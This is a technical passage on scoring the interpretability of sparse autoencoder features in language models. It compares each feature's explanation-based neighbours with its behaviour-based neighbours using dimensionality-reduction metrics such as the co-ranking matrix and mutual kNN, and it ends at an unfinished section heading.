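# Using neighbourhood-preservation metrics from dimensionality reduction to score the interpretability of model features

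## Features, their explanations, and the idea of comparing neighbourhoods

Dimensionality reduction methods turn data with many coordinates per item into data with few, often two, so that a person can look at the result. A flat picture cannot keep every distance, so neighbourhood-preservation metrics measure how well it keeps neighbours together by comparing each item's nearest neighbours before and after the reduction. In interpretability research, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, researchers can break a language model's internal activity into thousands or millions of units called features, and another language model can write a short explanation of each. Nobody can check all of those explanations by hand. But if they are any good, features with similar explanations should behave alike, and neighbourhood-preservation metrics offer a way to measure how far they do.

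### What a feature is and where its explanation comes from

A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each layer it represents each token as a long list of numbers, its activations. Each position in this list is a neuron, and individual neurons are hard to interpret. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe one neuron in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. They suspect the cause is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by representing each concept with its own combination of neurons, so that any one neuron takes part in many concepts.

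A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that researchers train to undo this mixing. Its encoder turns an activation vector **x** into a longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds **x** from that list:

$$\mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Here **d**ᵢ is a fixed direction in activation space, fᵢ(**x**) is how strongly that direction is present on this token, and **b** is a constant. Training penalises the error in the rebuilt vector and the total size of the fᵢ. The second penalty pushes most of the fᵢ to zero. A feature is one of these learned directions together with its activation, and the set of features is the dictionary. Bricken and colleagues concentrated on a dictionary of 4,096 features for a layer of 512 neurons. Less than eight months later, in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues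 (2024) trained dictionaries of roughly 1, 4 and 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token. One feature in the largest dictionary is active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge and, more weakly, on similar bridges and other monuments.

Features come out of training without names. People labelled the "Golden Gate Bridge" feature by reading the text on which it is active. When there are millions of features, they use a language model to do this, a practice that *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu et al., 2025) traces to OpenAI's use of GPT-4 to explain neurons in GPT-2.

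Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built a widely used open pipeline for explaining features. It runs the model over ten million tokens of text and records where each feature is active. For each feature, it picks 40 snippets of 32 tokens, marks the active tokens, includes their activation strengths, and prompts Llama 3.1 70B for a concise description of what the snippets share. For a feature active in phrases such as "will return to" and "were forced to retreat", the description began "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change".

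Each explanation is a guess from a sample of text snippets, and it depends on which snippets are chosen. When Paulo and colleagues used only the snippets with the strongest activations, the explanations were specific but didn't cover weaker activations. Snippets from across the whole range sometimes produced explanations too broad to be useful. Some features can't be described this way at all. One in Gemma 2 9B makes the model produce words related to reputation, but the text that activates it has no simple pattern. The pipeline writes an explanation for such a feature anyway, so someone has to check which explanations are accurate.

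### How researchers usually score an explanation

The standard approach is to give the explanation to another language model and test whether it can predict where the feature is active. In *detection*, the scorer predicts whether the feature is active anywhere in a snippet. In *fuzzing*, some tokens in the snippet are marked, and the scorer judges whether the feature is active on those tokens. In *simulation*, an older method that costs far more to run, the scorer predicts the activation strength at every token. Paulo and colleagues compared all three with human ratings of 81 explanations. Fuzzing agreed best with the ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.69, compared with 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

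Each feature adds to the cost of scoring. Paulo and colleagues estimated that fuzzing 100,000 features at 2024 prices would cost $676 with Llama 70B and about nine times as much with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. About 12 million features in the 34-million-feature dictionary are ever active, and fuzzing those once with Llama 70B would have cost around $81,000. Newer methods of writing explanations require more model calls. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026), an agent proposes competing explanations and tests them on purpose-made prompts, which produces better explanations than writing them in one go.

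Detection and fuzzing score each explanation separately by testing it against text, though the choice of text sometimes brings in neighbouring features. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses detection-style scoring with two sets of inactive snippets, one random and one from places where a feature with a similar direction is active. The explanation "bridges" would score well for the Golden Gate feature against random text but much worse against text about other bridges, so whether an explanation is good enough depends partly on which other features are nearby.

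### What a map does to neighbours

In a set of ten thousand small images of handwritten digits, each with 784 pixels, every image is a point in a space of 784 dimensions, which nobody can look at. *Visualizing Data using t-SNE* (van der Maaten and Hinton, 2008) introduced t-SNE, a method that gives each image a position in a two- or three-dimensional map so that similar images tend to sit close together. On a good map, the sevens form one clump and the zeros another.

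UMAP (McInnes, Healy and Melville, 2018) does a similar job and runs faster. It finds each point's nearest neighbours in the original space and rescales the distances to them, so that it treats dense and sparse regions comparably. It combines these neighbourhoods into one network of weighted links. Then it moves the points in the low-dimensional space to make the links there match the original ones as closely as possible.

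A two-dimensional map can rarely preserve every neighbourhood, so some neighbours end up apart. A quality measure checks for this by comparing two lists for each image, such as a handwritten seven: its ten nearest images by pixel values and its ten nearest on the map. The original pixel space is the *reference space*, the one taken as given. An image that appears only in the map's list is a *false neighbour*, and one that appears only in the reference list is a *missing neighbour*. The map's score is the agreement between the two lists, averaged over all ten thousand images.

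Researchers also draw features this way. Bricken and colleagues put their 4,096 features and another 512 from a smaller dictionary into a single UMAP picture, using the feature directions as the original space. These pictures have the usual faults. For example, *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows two features for music albums that are nearest neighbours by direction, but the UMAP picture distorts their closeness.

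People who browse such a map tend to read the explanations of nearby dots to see whether they belong together. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a reposting of the 2024 work, does the same using distances between the feature directions themselves. Features for Alcatraz and the Presidio are close to the Golden Gate Bridge feature, those for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite are further away, and those for tourist attractions in other regions, such as the Isle of Skye, are further still. The paper concludes that distance between directions "maps roughly onto relatedness in concept space". This may well be right, but the evidence is a few neighbourhoods picked for their interest, with no score and no estimate of how related a random handful of features would have looked to the same readers.

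### The same question, asked of features

Measuring this requires placing the features of one dictionary in two spaces and listing each feature's neighbours in both. In the *functional* space, two features are close when they behave alike, for example by being active on the same text. In the *semantic* space, two features are close when their explanations have similar meanings, as judged by an embedding model (a network that turns a text into a vector). A feature's functional and semantic neighbourhoods are its k nearest features in the corresponding space.

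| | Dimensionality reduction | Features |
|---|---|---|
| Items | data points | features of one dictionary |
| Reference space | the original coordinates | behaviour (functional space) |
| Map | positions in the picture | explanations (semantic space) |
| False neighbour | close in the picture only | similar explanation, different behaviour |
| Missing neighbour | close in the original data only | similar behaviour, different explanation |
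| Origin of the map | an algorithm fits it to the reference space | a language model writes it, one feature at a time |

Suppose, with k = 4, that the Golden Gate feature's functional neighbours are features for Alcatraz, the Presidio, fog and suspension bridges, and its semantic neighbours are features for Alcatraz, suspension bridges, the Brooklyn Bridge and Sydney Harbour Bridge. The lists share two of their four features. The two false neighbours are bridges in other cities, and the two missing neighbours relate to San Francisco, so a reasonable guess is that the explanation emphasises bridges and omits San Francisco.

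*SFAL* (Mercorio, Pallucchini and colleagues, 2025) scores features by comparing lists like these, but its formula comes from information retrieval, the study of search engines, rather than from dimensionality reduction.

### Where the analogy breaks

The last row of the table shows a problem with the comparison. UMAP computes its map from the reference space and adjusts it to agree with that space, so any disagreement is an error in the map. The explainer model, however, writes each explanation from a few dozen snippets for one feature, without access to the other explanations. No later step adjusts the explanations to make neighbour lists agree, which in one way makes agreement more impressive.

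But the two spaces are not independent either, because explanations come from examples of activity, and activity also defines the functional space. If two features are active on the same sentences, the prompts for their explanations will contain overlapping snippets, so the explanations will probably be similar whether or not they are right.

Neither space is ground truth. In dimensionality reduction the original coordinates are the data, so a map that departs from them is wrong by definition. For features, the functional space is one of several ways to measure behaviour, and neighbours in behaviour need not be neighbours in meaning. Yan and colleagues searched for "fox" in the dictionaries of Gemma 2 2B and kept getting features for Fox News, with a wolf feature as the nearest neighbour by direction. Presumably the word "fox" links the two. If directions define the functional space, the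 explanation "Fox News" is missing "wolf" as a neighbour, even though the explanation is correct.

The semantic space is also imperfect, since an embedding model may place two explanations close together when they share a word but not a meaning. Treating the functional space as the reference therefore determines which disagreements count as false neighbours and which as missing ones, but not which space is wrong.

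### Four requirements for a score

The difficulties with existing scores suggest that a principled score should have a known value for chance, produce errors that a person can interpret, be comparable across dictionaries, and have a demonstrated link to whether explanations are right. No single paper lists these conditions.

Researchers often report fuzzing as balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on active and inactive snippets, which is 0.5 for a coin flip. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) found that 0.5 is much too low a baseline. In the fuzzing runs stored on Neuronpedia, a public database of features, the software that builds the test puts an average of 3.6 marks on an inactive snippet and 1.9 on an active one. A rule that counts marks and ignores the explanation scored 0.969, while the language models that read the explanation scored 0.838. The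 rule needs to know how many marks the inactive snippets carry, but a version without that information still scored 0.902 on 500 new features, compared with 0.844 for the models. The paper does not show that published rankings of features are wrong, but its results mean that a score of 0.838 alone is poor evidence that an explanation is good.

A chance baseline is easier to set for neighbour lists, because the expected overlap of two random lists depends only on k and the number of features. It is harder to find the equivalent of the mark-counting rule, a property of the data that produces overlap regardless of the explanations' content.

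A low fuzzing score can mean that the explanation is bad or that the feature has no pattern to explain. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, tried to separate the two by dropping the explanation. They showed people four snippets on which a feature is active and one on which it is not, and asked them to pick the odd one out. People picked correctly 65% of the time over 56 features, compared with 20% expected from guessing. Neighbour lists have the advantage that each error is a particular feature, whose text and explanation a person can inspect. However, they don't remove the ambiguity, because a feature with no pattern will probably have poor agreement between its lists under any explanation.

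People want scores largely to judge whether one SAE is better than another. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) varied the text corpus, the random draw of examples, the explainer model and the phrasing of the explanation, and compared the effect with that of changing the SAE. For simulation scores on the small model Pythia-160M, the random draw alone accounted for 59% of the variance and the SAE architecture for less than 7%. The explanations stayed similar even when the scores changed a lot. This is mildly encouraging for a semantic space, which should be fairly stable from run to run, but it also means that similarity between explanations did not capture whatever was changing the scores.

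Dictionary size adds a difficulty specific to neighbour lists. Templeton and colleagues found one San Francisco feature in their 1-million-feature dictionary, two in the 4-million one and eleven in the 34-million one. With k = 10, the list for each of those eleven could consist entirely of the other ten, so the same k covers a much smaller neighbourhood in the larger dictionary.

An interpretability metric needs a demonstrated link to whether explanations are right, as well as a sensible definition. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), a study of SAEs for vision models, reports that standard interpretability metrics do not correlate with one another or with a caption-based score. According to the paper's user study, that score captures explanation quality as people perceive it.

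This kind of check is more important for neighbourhood scores than for most others, because they depend only on how explanations are arranged relative to one another. If an explainer swapped "French" and "Spanish" in every explanation, the French features would still have each other as semantic neighbours, and so would the Spanish ones. The overlap between semantic and behavioural neighbours would hardly change, even though every swapped explanation would be wrong.

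## Building the semantic and the functional neighbourhoods

Every neighbourhood score compares two lists of neighbours for each feature, and how a researcher builds those lists can matter as much as the formula that compares them. The semantic list depends on how the explanations are worded and how the software handles ties. The functional list depends on how the researcher defines similar behaviour. There are at least four reasonable definitions, and they often produce different lists.

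### Ranking explanations by meaning

For the semantic list, the similarity of two explanations is the cosine of the angle between their embedding vectors, which is the dot product of the vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Mercorio and colleagues also rank explanations by cosine similarity.

Explainer models often reuse stock phrases such as "references to", and the encoder embeds the phrase along with the content. This can make unrelated explanations score as more similar than related ones. Suppose the stock phrase and the word "bridges" each supply half of the squared length of the vector for "references to bridges". "References to tax law" shares only the stock phrase, so its cosine with "references to bridges" is 0.5. If "suspension cables", written without the phrase, has a cosine of 0.6 with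 "bridges", its cosine with the full explanation is 0.6 × √0.5, or about 0.42, so tax law ranks above suspension cables. "References to suspension cables" would have scored 0.8.

If every explanation carried the phrase with the same weight, all the cosines would shift together and the ranking would stay the same. Uneven use distorts the ranking, for example when two explainer models each wrote part of the dictionary. Real encoders don't combine phrases by simple addition, but stripping stock openings before embedding takes little effort.

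### Identical explanations and ties

Different features often get the same short explanation. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) reanalysed 722 features that researchers had labelled by hand in Gemma 2 2B and the small model Pythia 70M. The researchers had used only 235 different labels, and 82% of features shared their label with at least one other. The label "plural nouns" covered 101 features. On average, knowing a feature's label left as much uncertainty about which feature it was as a choice among seven.

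These figures pool many layers and both models, so a single dictionary would contain fewer repeats. Even so, all ten features labelled "she" came from one layer and component. McCann expects automatic explanations to repeat at least as often, but did not test this. The hand-written labels averaged three words, though, so the longer descriptions from some automatic pipelines may well repeat less.

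Identical texts have identical embeddings, so their cosine is 1. Suppose one dictionary contained 101 "plural nouns" features. With k = 10, each would have 100 candidates tied for ten places. Many sorting routines break ties by index, the feature's position in the dictionary, which is unrelated to its meaning. The ten features with the lowest indices would then fill the lists of almost all the others. Soares, Gawade and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* that a neighbour-overlap score is ill-defined when ties make the neighbourhood ambiguous.

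A better approach is to average over all the ways of breaking the tie. If t features tie for the last m places, and r of them are functional neighbours, filling those places at random gives rm/t matches on average. In the example, suppose four of the 100 features tied for the last 10 places are functional neighbours. Breaking the tie by index order could give anywhere from zero to four matches, whereas the average is 4 × 10/100 = 0.4.

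It also helps to know whether the repeated explanations belong to features that are alike. *SAEExplainer* (2026) takes the 10% of feature pairs with the least similar directions and calculates the share whose explanations are among the most similar 10% of all pairs. This share would be about 10% if explanations were unrelated to directions, so a value near 10% is a bad sign.

### Four ways for features to behave alike

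| Functional similarity | Two features are close when | What it requires | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-activation | they are active on the same text | activations over a corpus | features with the same role in different texts |
| Decoder direction | they add similar vectors to the activations | the SAE's weights | when each feature is active |
| Output effect | their directions favour the same output tokens | the weights of the SAE and the model | effects that pass through later layers |
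| Intervention effect | removing either one changes the output in the same way | extra model runs for every feature | effects on text outside the test set |

The first two can disagree completely. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, measure co-activation between features j and k as

$$\rho_{jk} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[f_j f_k]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[f_j^2]\;\mathbb{E}[f_k^2]}}$$

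where f is the activation strength and the averages run over the text. They prove that an SAE which rebuilds its inputs perfectly can contain two features with a decoder cosine of 1 and ρ = 0, or with a decoder cosine of 0 and ρ = 1.

Feature splitting could produce the first case. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a "punctuation marks" feature that splits into separate features for commas, periods and question marks. If the comma and period features kept the same decoder direction, their cosine would be 1, but they would never be active on the same token, because no token is both a comma and a period. Over passages of 256 tokens, they would nearly always appear together. Co-activation therefore depends heavily on the length of text over which it is measured.

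**Decoder direction** takes the least compute, since it requires no text. It also tracks co-activation well when the directions are close. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) compared two GPT-2 dictionaries and found an R² of 0.87 between decoder cosine and activation similarity for cosines above 0.5. But many neighbours have cosines below 0.5, and this R² does not indicate how well the two measures agree in that range.

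Decoder direction is also related to explanations. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) compared decoder cosine with the similarity of explanation embeddings for 95,206 feature pairs from 136 SAEs. The rank correlation was 0.42, and it was positive in 130 of the 136 SAEs when computed separately for each SAE. The paper uses this result to justify decoder cosine as a measure of meaning, which assumes that the explanations are sound. With a neighbourhood score, we instead take behaviour as given and judge the explanations, so the same correlation can't support both conclusions at once.

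Decoder cosine can also miss causal relationships. Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026), in *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, studied triples in Pythia-160M: a feature from one layer, a feature written by the next layer's MLP (a block that processes each token separately), and a target feature in the result. They removed the MLP feature and counted the effect as strong if the target moved by at least two standard deviations. In 88% of the 38,125 triples with a strong effect, neither of the first two features had a decoder cosine of 0.7 or more with the target. A partial check in Gemma 3 4B gave 54%. A high cosine was still informative, since 70% of triples in which the MLP feature and the target had a cosine of at least 0.7 showed a strong effect, compared with 14.5% of all triples. The study concerns influence between features in different dictionaries,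 so it bears only indirectly on similarity within one dictionary.

**Output effect** is measured by passing a feature's decoder direction through the model's final layer, which turns activations into a score for each possible next token. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) uses this to identify the tokens a feature promotes. One feature in Gemma 2 9B promotes "freezer", "ice" and "chilled". Comparing the whole vectors of token scores would give a functional space in which features with quite different directions could be neighbours.

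Liu and Deng tested the readings by removing features while the model ran. In 88–100% of pairs, depending on the layer, removing a feature with a coherent set of promoted tokens changed the score of its top token more than removing a matched feature did. But only about a quarter of Gemma 2 features passed the test for a coherent set. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share rose from near zero in the first layers to over half in the last. The exact shares depend on thresholds that Liu and Deng set by inspection. For features that fail the test, a ranking by output tokens may be mostly noise, particularly in layers far from the output.

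**Intervention effect** is the most direct measure and takes the most compute. A researcher removes a feature's contribution, runs the rest of the model, and records the change in the output. Suvorikova and colleagues compare these changes text by text. They show that if the output responds linearly, the resulting similarity equals ρ multiplied by the cosine between the two features' output effects, so it can never exceed ρ. If two features are never active on the same token, they score zero even when removing either would suppress the same word. Averaging each feature's effects before comparing them would avoid this.

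Both kinds of effect raise a further difficulty, because explanations usually describe the text on which a feature is active, and the feature's effect on the output may have a different meaning. *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a feature that is active on "cat" and promotes words such as "cute" and "lovely". Among the paper's Gemma 2 2B features with reliable descriptions of both input and output, the two meanings were not equivalent in 70.7% of cases. An output-based space would place the cat feature near others that promote affectionate words, so the explanation "cats" would score badly even though it is accurate.

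Co-activation is therefore the fairest reference for explanations written from activating text. But Mercorio and colleagues mention that a verb and its direct object may be active together without meaning similar things. Some agreement is also built in, as with any reference based on activity, because the explanations come from activity too. Decoder direction is a useful second reference because it doesn't use the text snippets. If an explainer's score improves against one reference but not the other, the improvement is somewhat suspect.

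### The phi coefficient

Researchers often reduce co-activation to yes or no. They cut a corpus into chunks and note which features are active anywhere in each chunk. For features A and B, let m₁₁ be the number of chunks with both active, m₁₀ with only A, m₀₁ with only B, and m₀₀ with neither. If A is active in n_A of N chunks and B in n_B, the phi coefficient is

$$\phi = \frac{m_{11}m_{00} - m_{10}m_{01}}{\sqrt{n_A(N-n_A)\,n_B(N-n_B)}}$$

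This is the ordinary correlation coefficient applied to yes/no data. It is 0 when the two features are independent and 1 when they are active in exactly the same chunks.

If A is active in 100 of 10,000 chunks, B in 80, and both in 40, then m₁₀ = 60, m₀₁ = 40 and m₀₀ = 9,860. The numerator is 40 × 9,860 − 60 × 40 = 392,000, the denominator is about 886,000, and φ ≈ 0.44. If C is active in 5,000 chunks, including all 100 of A's, then the numerator for A and C is 100 × 5,000 − 0 × 4,900 = 500,000, the denominator is about 4,975,000, and φ ≈ 0.10. B has a much higher phi with A than C does, even though C is active in all of A's chunks and B in only 40 of them.

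In fact 0.10 is the most that A and C could have reached. If A is the rarer feature, and p_A and p_C are the shares of chunks in which each is active, the maximum occurs when C is active wherever A is:

$$\phi_{\max} = \sqrt{\frac{p_A(1-p_C)}{p_C(1-p_A)}}$$

With p_A = 0.01 and p_C = 0.5 this gives 0.10. For A and B it is 0.89.

The low value is reasonable because C is active in half of all chunks. It would appear in about 50 of A's 100 chunks by chance, so it appears only twice as often as chance predicts. B would appear in 0.8 of them by chance and appears in 40, which is fifty times as often. But phi favours partners of similar frequency, which affects the neighbour lists. If A is the Golden Gate Bridge feature and C is a feature for place names, their explanations are related and C is active whenever A is, but C will rarely make A's functional list. If C is in A's semantic list, it then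 counts as a false neighbour.

Other measures of co-activation rank the same features differently. The table includes a fourth feature, D, which is active in 80 chunks but never in the same chunk as A.

| Measure | A and B | A and C | A and D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi | 0.44 | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Jaccard (chunks with both ÷ chunks with either) | 0.29 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Dice (twice the chunks with both ÷ sum of the two counts) | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0 |
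| Overlap (chunks with both ÷ count of the rarer feature) | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Simple matching (share of chunks where the two agree) | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.98 |

Simple matching barely separates B from D, because all three rare features are inactive in nearly every chunk. The overlap coefficient ranks C first, but it would also give 1.00 to any feature active in every chunk. Dividing phi by its maximum has nearly the same weakness, since a feature active in all but one chunk can reach the maximum with almost any other feature.

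Rare features can have a high phi by coincidence. If one feature is active in a single chunk, and another is active in that chunk and one more, their phi is about 0.71. That is higher than the phi of A and B in the example above, which share 40 chunks. Requiring each feature to be active in a minimum number of chunks prevents this, but it leaves out rare features.

A rare feature may also have fewer than k partners with a positive phi, especially when the chunks are short. If the software still fills the list, it adds the partners with the least negative values. For two rare features A and D that are never active together, phi is roughly −√(p_A p_D), so for a given A it is closest to zero when D is rarest. The remaining places therefore go to the rarest features in the dictionary, whatever they respond to. Mercorio and colleagues include only partners with positive values, which avoids this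 padding but leaves some lists short, so the score has to allow for lists of unequal length.

### Does co-activation match geometry?

Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, tested how far co-activation agrees with decoder direction across a whole dictionary. They ran 50,000 documents, in blocks of 256 tokens, through an SAE with about 16,000 features from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, and counted a feature as active when its activation exceeded 1. They then grouped the features once by co-activation and once by the cosine between decoder directions, and measured how much the two groupings had in common.

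Li and colleagues repeated this with all five measures in the table, and phi gave the closest match to geometry. Every measure recovered a group of features active on code and mathematics. To rule out chance, they shuffled the labels of the direction-based groups, and the real agreement was 954 standard deviations above the shuffled values. A classifier that predicted a feature's co-activation group from its direction scored 74 standard deviations higher than one given random directions.

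These numbers clearly show that the relationship exists, but they don't measure its strength. With thousands of features, even a modest association falls far outside the range that shuffling produces. The groups were also very coarse, such as code against English prose, whereas a list of ten neighbours requires much finer agreement. In a smaller analysis in the same paper, closer to this level of detail, features with closer directions had higher phi, but the pattern was weaker in layer 0 than in layer 12. The choice between co-activation and direction therefore probably changes the functional lists more in early layers.

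### Hubs

A hub is a point that appears in the nearest-neighbour lists of very many other points. One common cause is ranking by dot product, which grows with the length of the vectors as well as with how closely they align. For example, the point (1, 0) has a dot product of 0.9 with a close neighbour at (0.9, 0.1) and 50 with an outlier at (50, 50), so the outlier ranks first. Euclidean distance ranks the neighbour first, because it is 0.14 away and the outlier is 70 away.

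The same outlier ranks first for every point whose dot product with it is positive and not tiny. In a dictionary of 16,000 features whose vectors are spread evenly over all directions, close to half of the features meet this condition, so one vector could enter nearly 8,000 neighbour lists and push a true neighbour out of each.

Soares and colleagues tested how outliers affect neighbour lists by comparing a set of points with a copy in which they had moved 2% of the points a long way in random directions. They used 1,000 synthetic points and an image model's representations of 10,000 pictures. Since 98% of the points were unchanged, the overlap between neighbour lists should have stayed near 1. It did with Euclidean distance, but with dot products it fell almost to zero as the displaced points moved further out. They attribute the collapse to hubs and argue that even one outlier could cause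 it, though the experiment always moved 2%. They also warn that Euclidean distance is not guaranteed to prevent the problem in general.

Cosine similarity removes the effect of vector length, but it doesn't remove every hub. For vectors of length 1, it produces the same ranking as Euclidean distance. A vague explanation such as "common words in various contexts" may be moderately close to all the others, and breaking ties by index also creates hubs, as with the first ten "plural nouns" features. Counting how many neighbour lists each feature appears in helps find these hubs. If every list has k entries, the average count is k, so with k = 10, a feature that appears in 3,000 lists stands out.

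### Which features to leave out

**Dead features** are never or almost never active. Phi is undefined for a feature with no active chunks, and some software replaces it with 0, which ranks the dead feature above every partner with a negative phi. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* set its threshold for dead features at 10⁻⁴, over a window of 1,000 training steps. A feature can also look dead only because the corpus lacks its subject, as a feature for Korean text would in an English corpus. Such cases should be listed separately when a score is reported.

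**Near-duplicates** are features that encode the same or nearly the same concept, which the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls feature duplication. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) found five coffee features in a single SAE. Their activations on words chosen to fit their separate descriptions did not distinguish them. Like the eleven San Francisco features, these five could be each other's nearest neighbours in both spaces. With k = 4, they would then score perfectly, even if the explanation "coffee" does not capture how they differ.

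*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* counts two features as redundant when their decoder cosine is at least 0.7. Keeping one feature from each redundant group removes the easy matches, but it would also merge the comma and period features from the earlier example, which share a direction but respond to different tokens. Token-level co-activation is therefore worth checking before merging.

**Very dense features** are active in a large share of chunks. They can hardly enter a rare feature's neighbour list under phi, but they enter nearly all such lists under the overlap coefficient. There is no agreed density cutoff, but the formula for the maximum phi helps in choosing one. A feature active in 1% of chunks can reach a phi of at most 0.10 with a feature active in half of all chunks, and at most 0.30 with one active in a tenth.

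Researchers have to decide separately whether each excluded feature receives a score and whether it may appear in other features' neighbour lists. The first decision changes which features the average covers. The second changes the number of candidate neighbours, and so the overlap expected by chance. Two scores can't be compared, even for the same dictionary, unless these decisions are reported with them.

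Excluding features can also remove much of the disagreement that a score is meant to detect. Suvorikova and colleagues matched features between SAEs that differed only in their random starting values. The strongest features, which together held half of the total squared activation, accounted for 16–29% of the mismatch, while the weakest, which held a tenth, accounted for 28–40%. This is mismatch between dictionaries rather than between explanations and behaviour, but if weak features are also the hardest to explain, a strict activity threshold would raise the average score without improving any explanation.

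## Computing the scores from two lists of neighbours

Once each feature has a semantic order and a functional order, scoring only requires counting. Different formulas can give conflicting results for the same lists, so it helps to run them all on an example small enough to check by hand. The table shows an invented dictionary of six features, three for cities and three for punctuation, with each feature's neighbours listed from nearest to furthest.

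| Feature | Semantic order | Functional order |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | London, Berlin, quotation mark, semicolon, bracket | London, quotation mark, Berlin, semicolon, bracket |
| London | Paris, Berlin, quotation mark, semicolon, bracket | Paris, Berlin, semicolon, quotation mark, bracket |
| Berlin | Paris, London, quotation mark, semicolon, bracket | Paris, London, semicolon, bracket, quotation mark |
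| Semicolon | bracket, quotation mark, Berlin, London, Paris | bracket, quotation mark, Berlin, London, Paris |
| Bracket | semicolon, quotation mark, Berlin, London, Paris | semicolon, Paris, quotation mark, Berlin, London |
| Quotation mark | semicolon, bracket, Paris, London, Berlin | Paris, semicolon, bracket, London, Berlin |

With k = 2, each neighbourhood is the first two entries in its order. The functional space is the reference, so for Paris, Berlin is a false neighbour and the quotation mark is a missing neighbour.

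### Ranks and the co-ranking matrix

Write ρᵢⱼ for the place of feature j in feature i's functional order, and rᵢⱼ for its place in the semantic order. When i is Paris and j is Berlin, ρ = 3 and r = 2. Lee and Verleysen (2008), in *Quality assessment of nonlinear dimensionality reduction based on K-ary neighborhoods*, showed that the common neighbourhood scores are all sums over one table of ranks, the co-ranking matrix. The entry in row a and column b counts the ordered pairs of features with functional rank a and semantic rank b:

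$$q_{ab} = \#\{(i,j) : \rho_{ij} = a \text{ and } r_{ij} = b\}$$

| Functional rank | Semantic rank 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

The 5 in the corner means that five of the six features have the same nearest neighbour in both spaces. The exception is the quotation mark, whose nearest functional neighbour, Paris, is only third in its semantic order. The 1 further along the top row counts that pair. If the two orders agreed everywhere, the diagonal would hold five 6s and every other entry would be zero.

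Cutting the matrix after row k and column k divides it into four blocks. For k = 2, the top-left block holds the 9 shared neighbours, the bottom-left block the 3 false neighbours, and the top-right block the 3 missing neighbours. The bottom-right block holds pairs that are neighbours in neither space, and the scores below don't use it. Lee and Verleysen call false neighbours "hard intrusions" and missing neighbours "hard extrusions", and these terms recur in the dimensionality reduction literature.

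The matrix requires unique ranks. Lee and Verleysen break ties by index, the method that failed for the "plural nouns" features. The averaging rule for tied places gives the expected number of shared neighbours, but not the ranks. For scores that use ranks, the simplest remedy is to break ties at random several times and average the resulting scores.

Ranks also take more computation than lists. Sorting every order in full takes time proportional to N² log N (Lee and Verleysen, 2010, *Scale-independent quality criteria for dimensionality reduction*). A score that only counts shared neighbours needs just the top k entries of each order, while a score based on ranks needs the exact place of each false neighbour, which may be thousands of places down.

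### Neighbourhood overlap, also known as mutual kNN

Neighbourhood overlap is the top-left block divided by its largest possible value:

$$Q(k) = \frac{1}{kN}\sum_{a=1}^{k}\sum_{b=1}^{k} q_{ab}$$

In the example, the London, Berlin and semicolon features each keep both neighbours, and the other three each keep one. That makes 9 shared neighbours out of 12, so Q(2) = 0.75.

Researchers who compare neural networks with one another use the same quantity under a different name, mutual k-nearest-neighbour alignment or mutual kNN. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) defines it as the average overlap between the nearest-neighbour sets of two models. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) writes it as

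$$s = \frac{1}{mk}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \left|\mathcal{N}_k^A(i) \cap \mathcal{N}_k^B(i)\right|$$

where m is the number of inputs and 𝒩ₖᴬ(i) is the set of k inputs nearest to input i in model A. If the inputs are features, model A is the functional space and model B is the semantic space, the sum counts exactly the pairs in the top-left block, so s = Q(k).

Q(k) therefore shares the known properties of mutual kNN. It depends only on the rank order of distances, as *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out, so stretching one of the spaces changes the score only if neighbours change places. It also approaches 1 as k approaches the size of the full set, which *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) calls trivial. When k = N − 1, every list contains every other feature.

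"Mutual" here means shared between the two spaces, not that two features list each other. In a related score, cycle-kNN, a feature passes if at least one of its neighbours in one space has it as a neighbour in the other. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* describes this as stricter than mutual kNN, but it can also be far more lenient, because one such neighbour is enough. In the example, all six features pass, so the score is 1.

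### Correcting the overlap for chance

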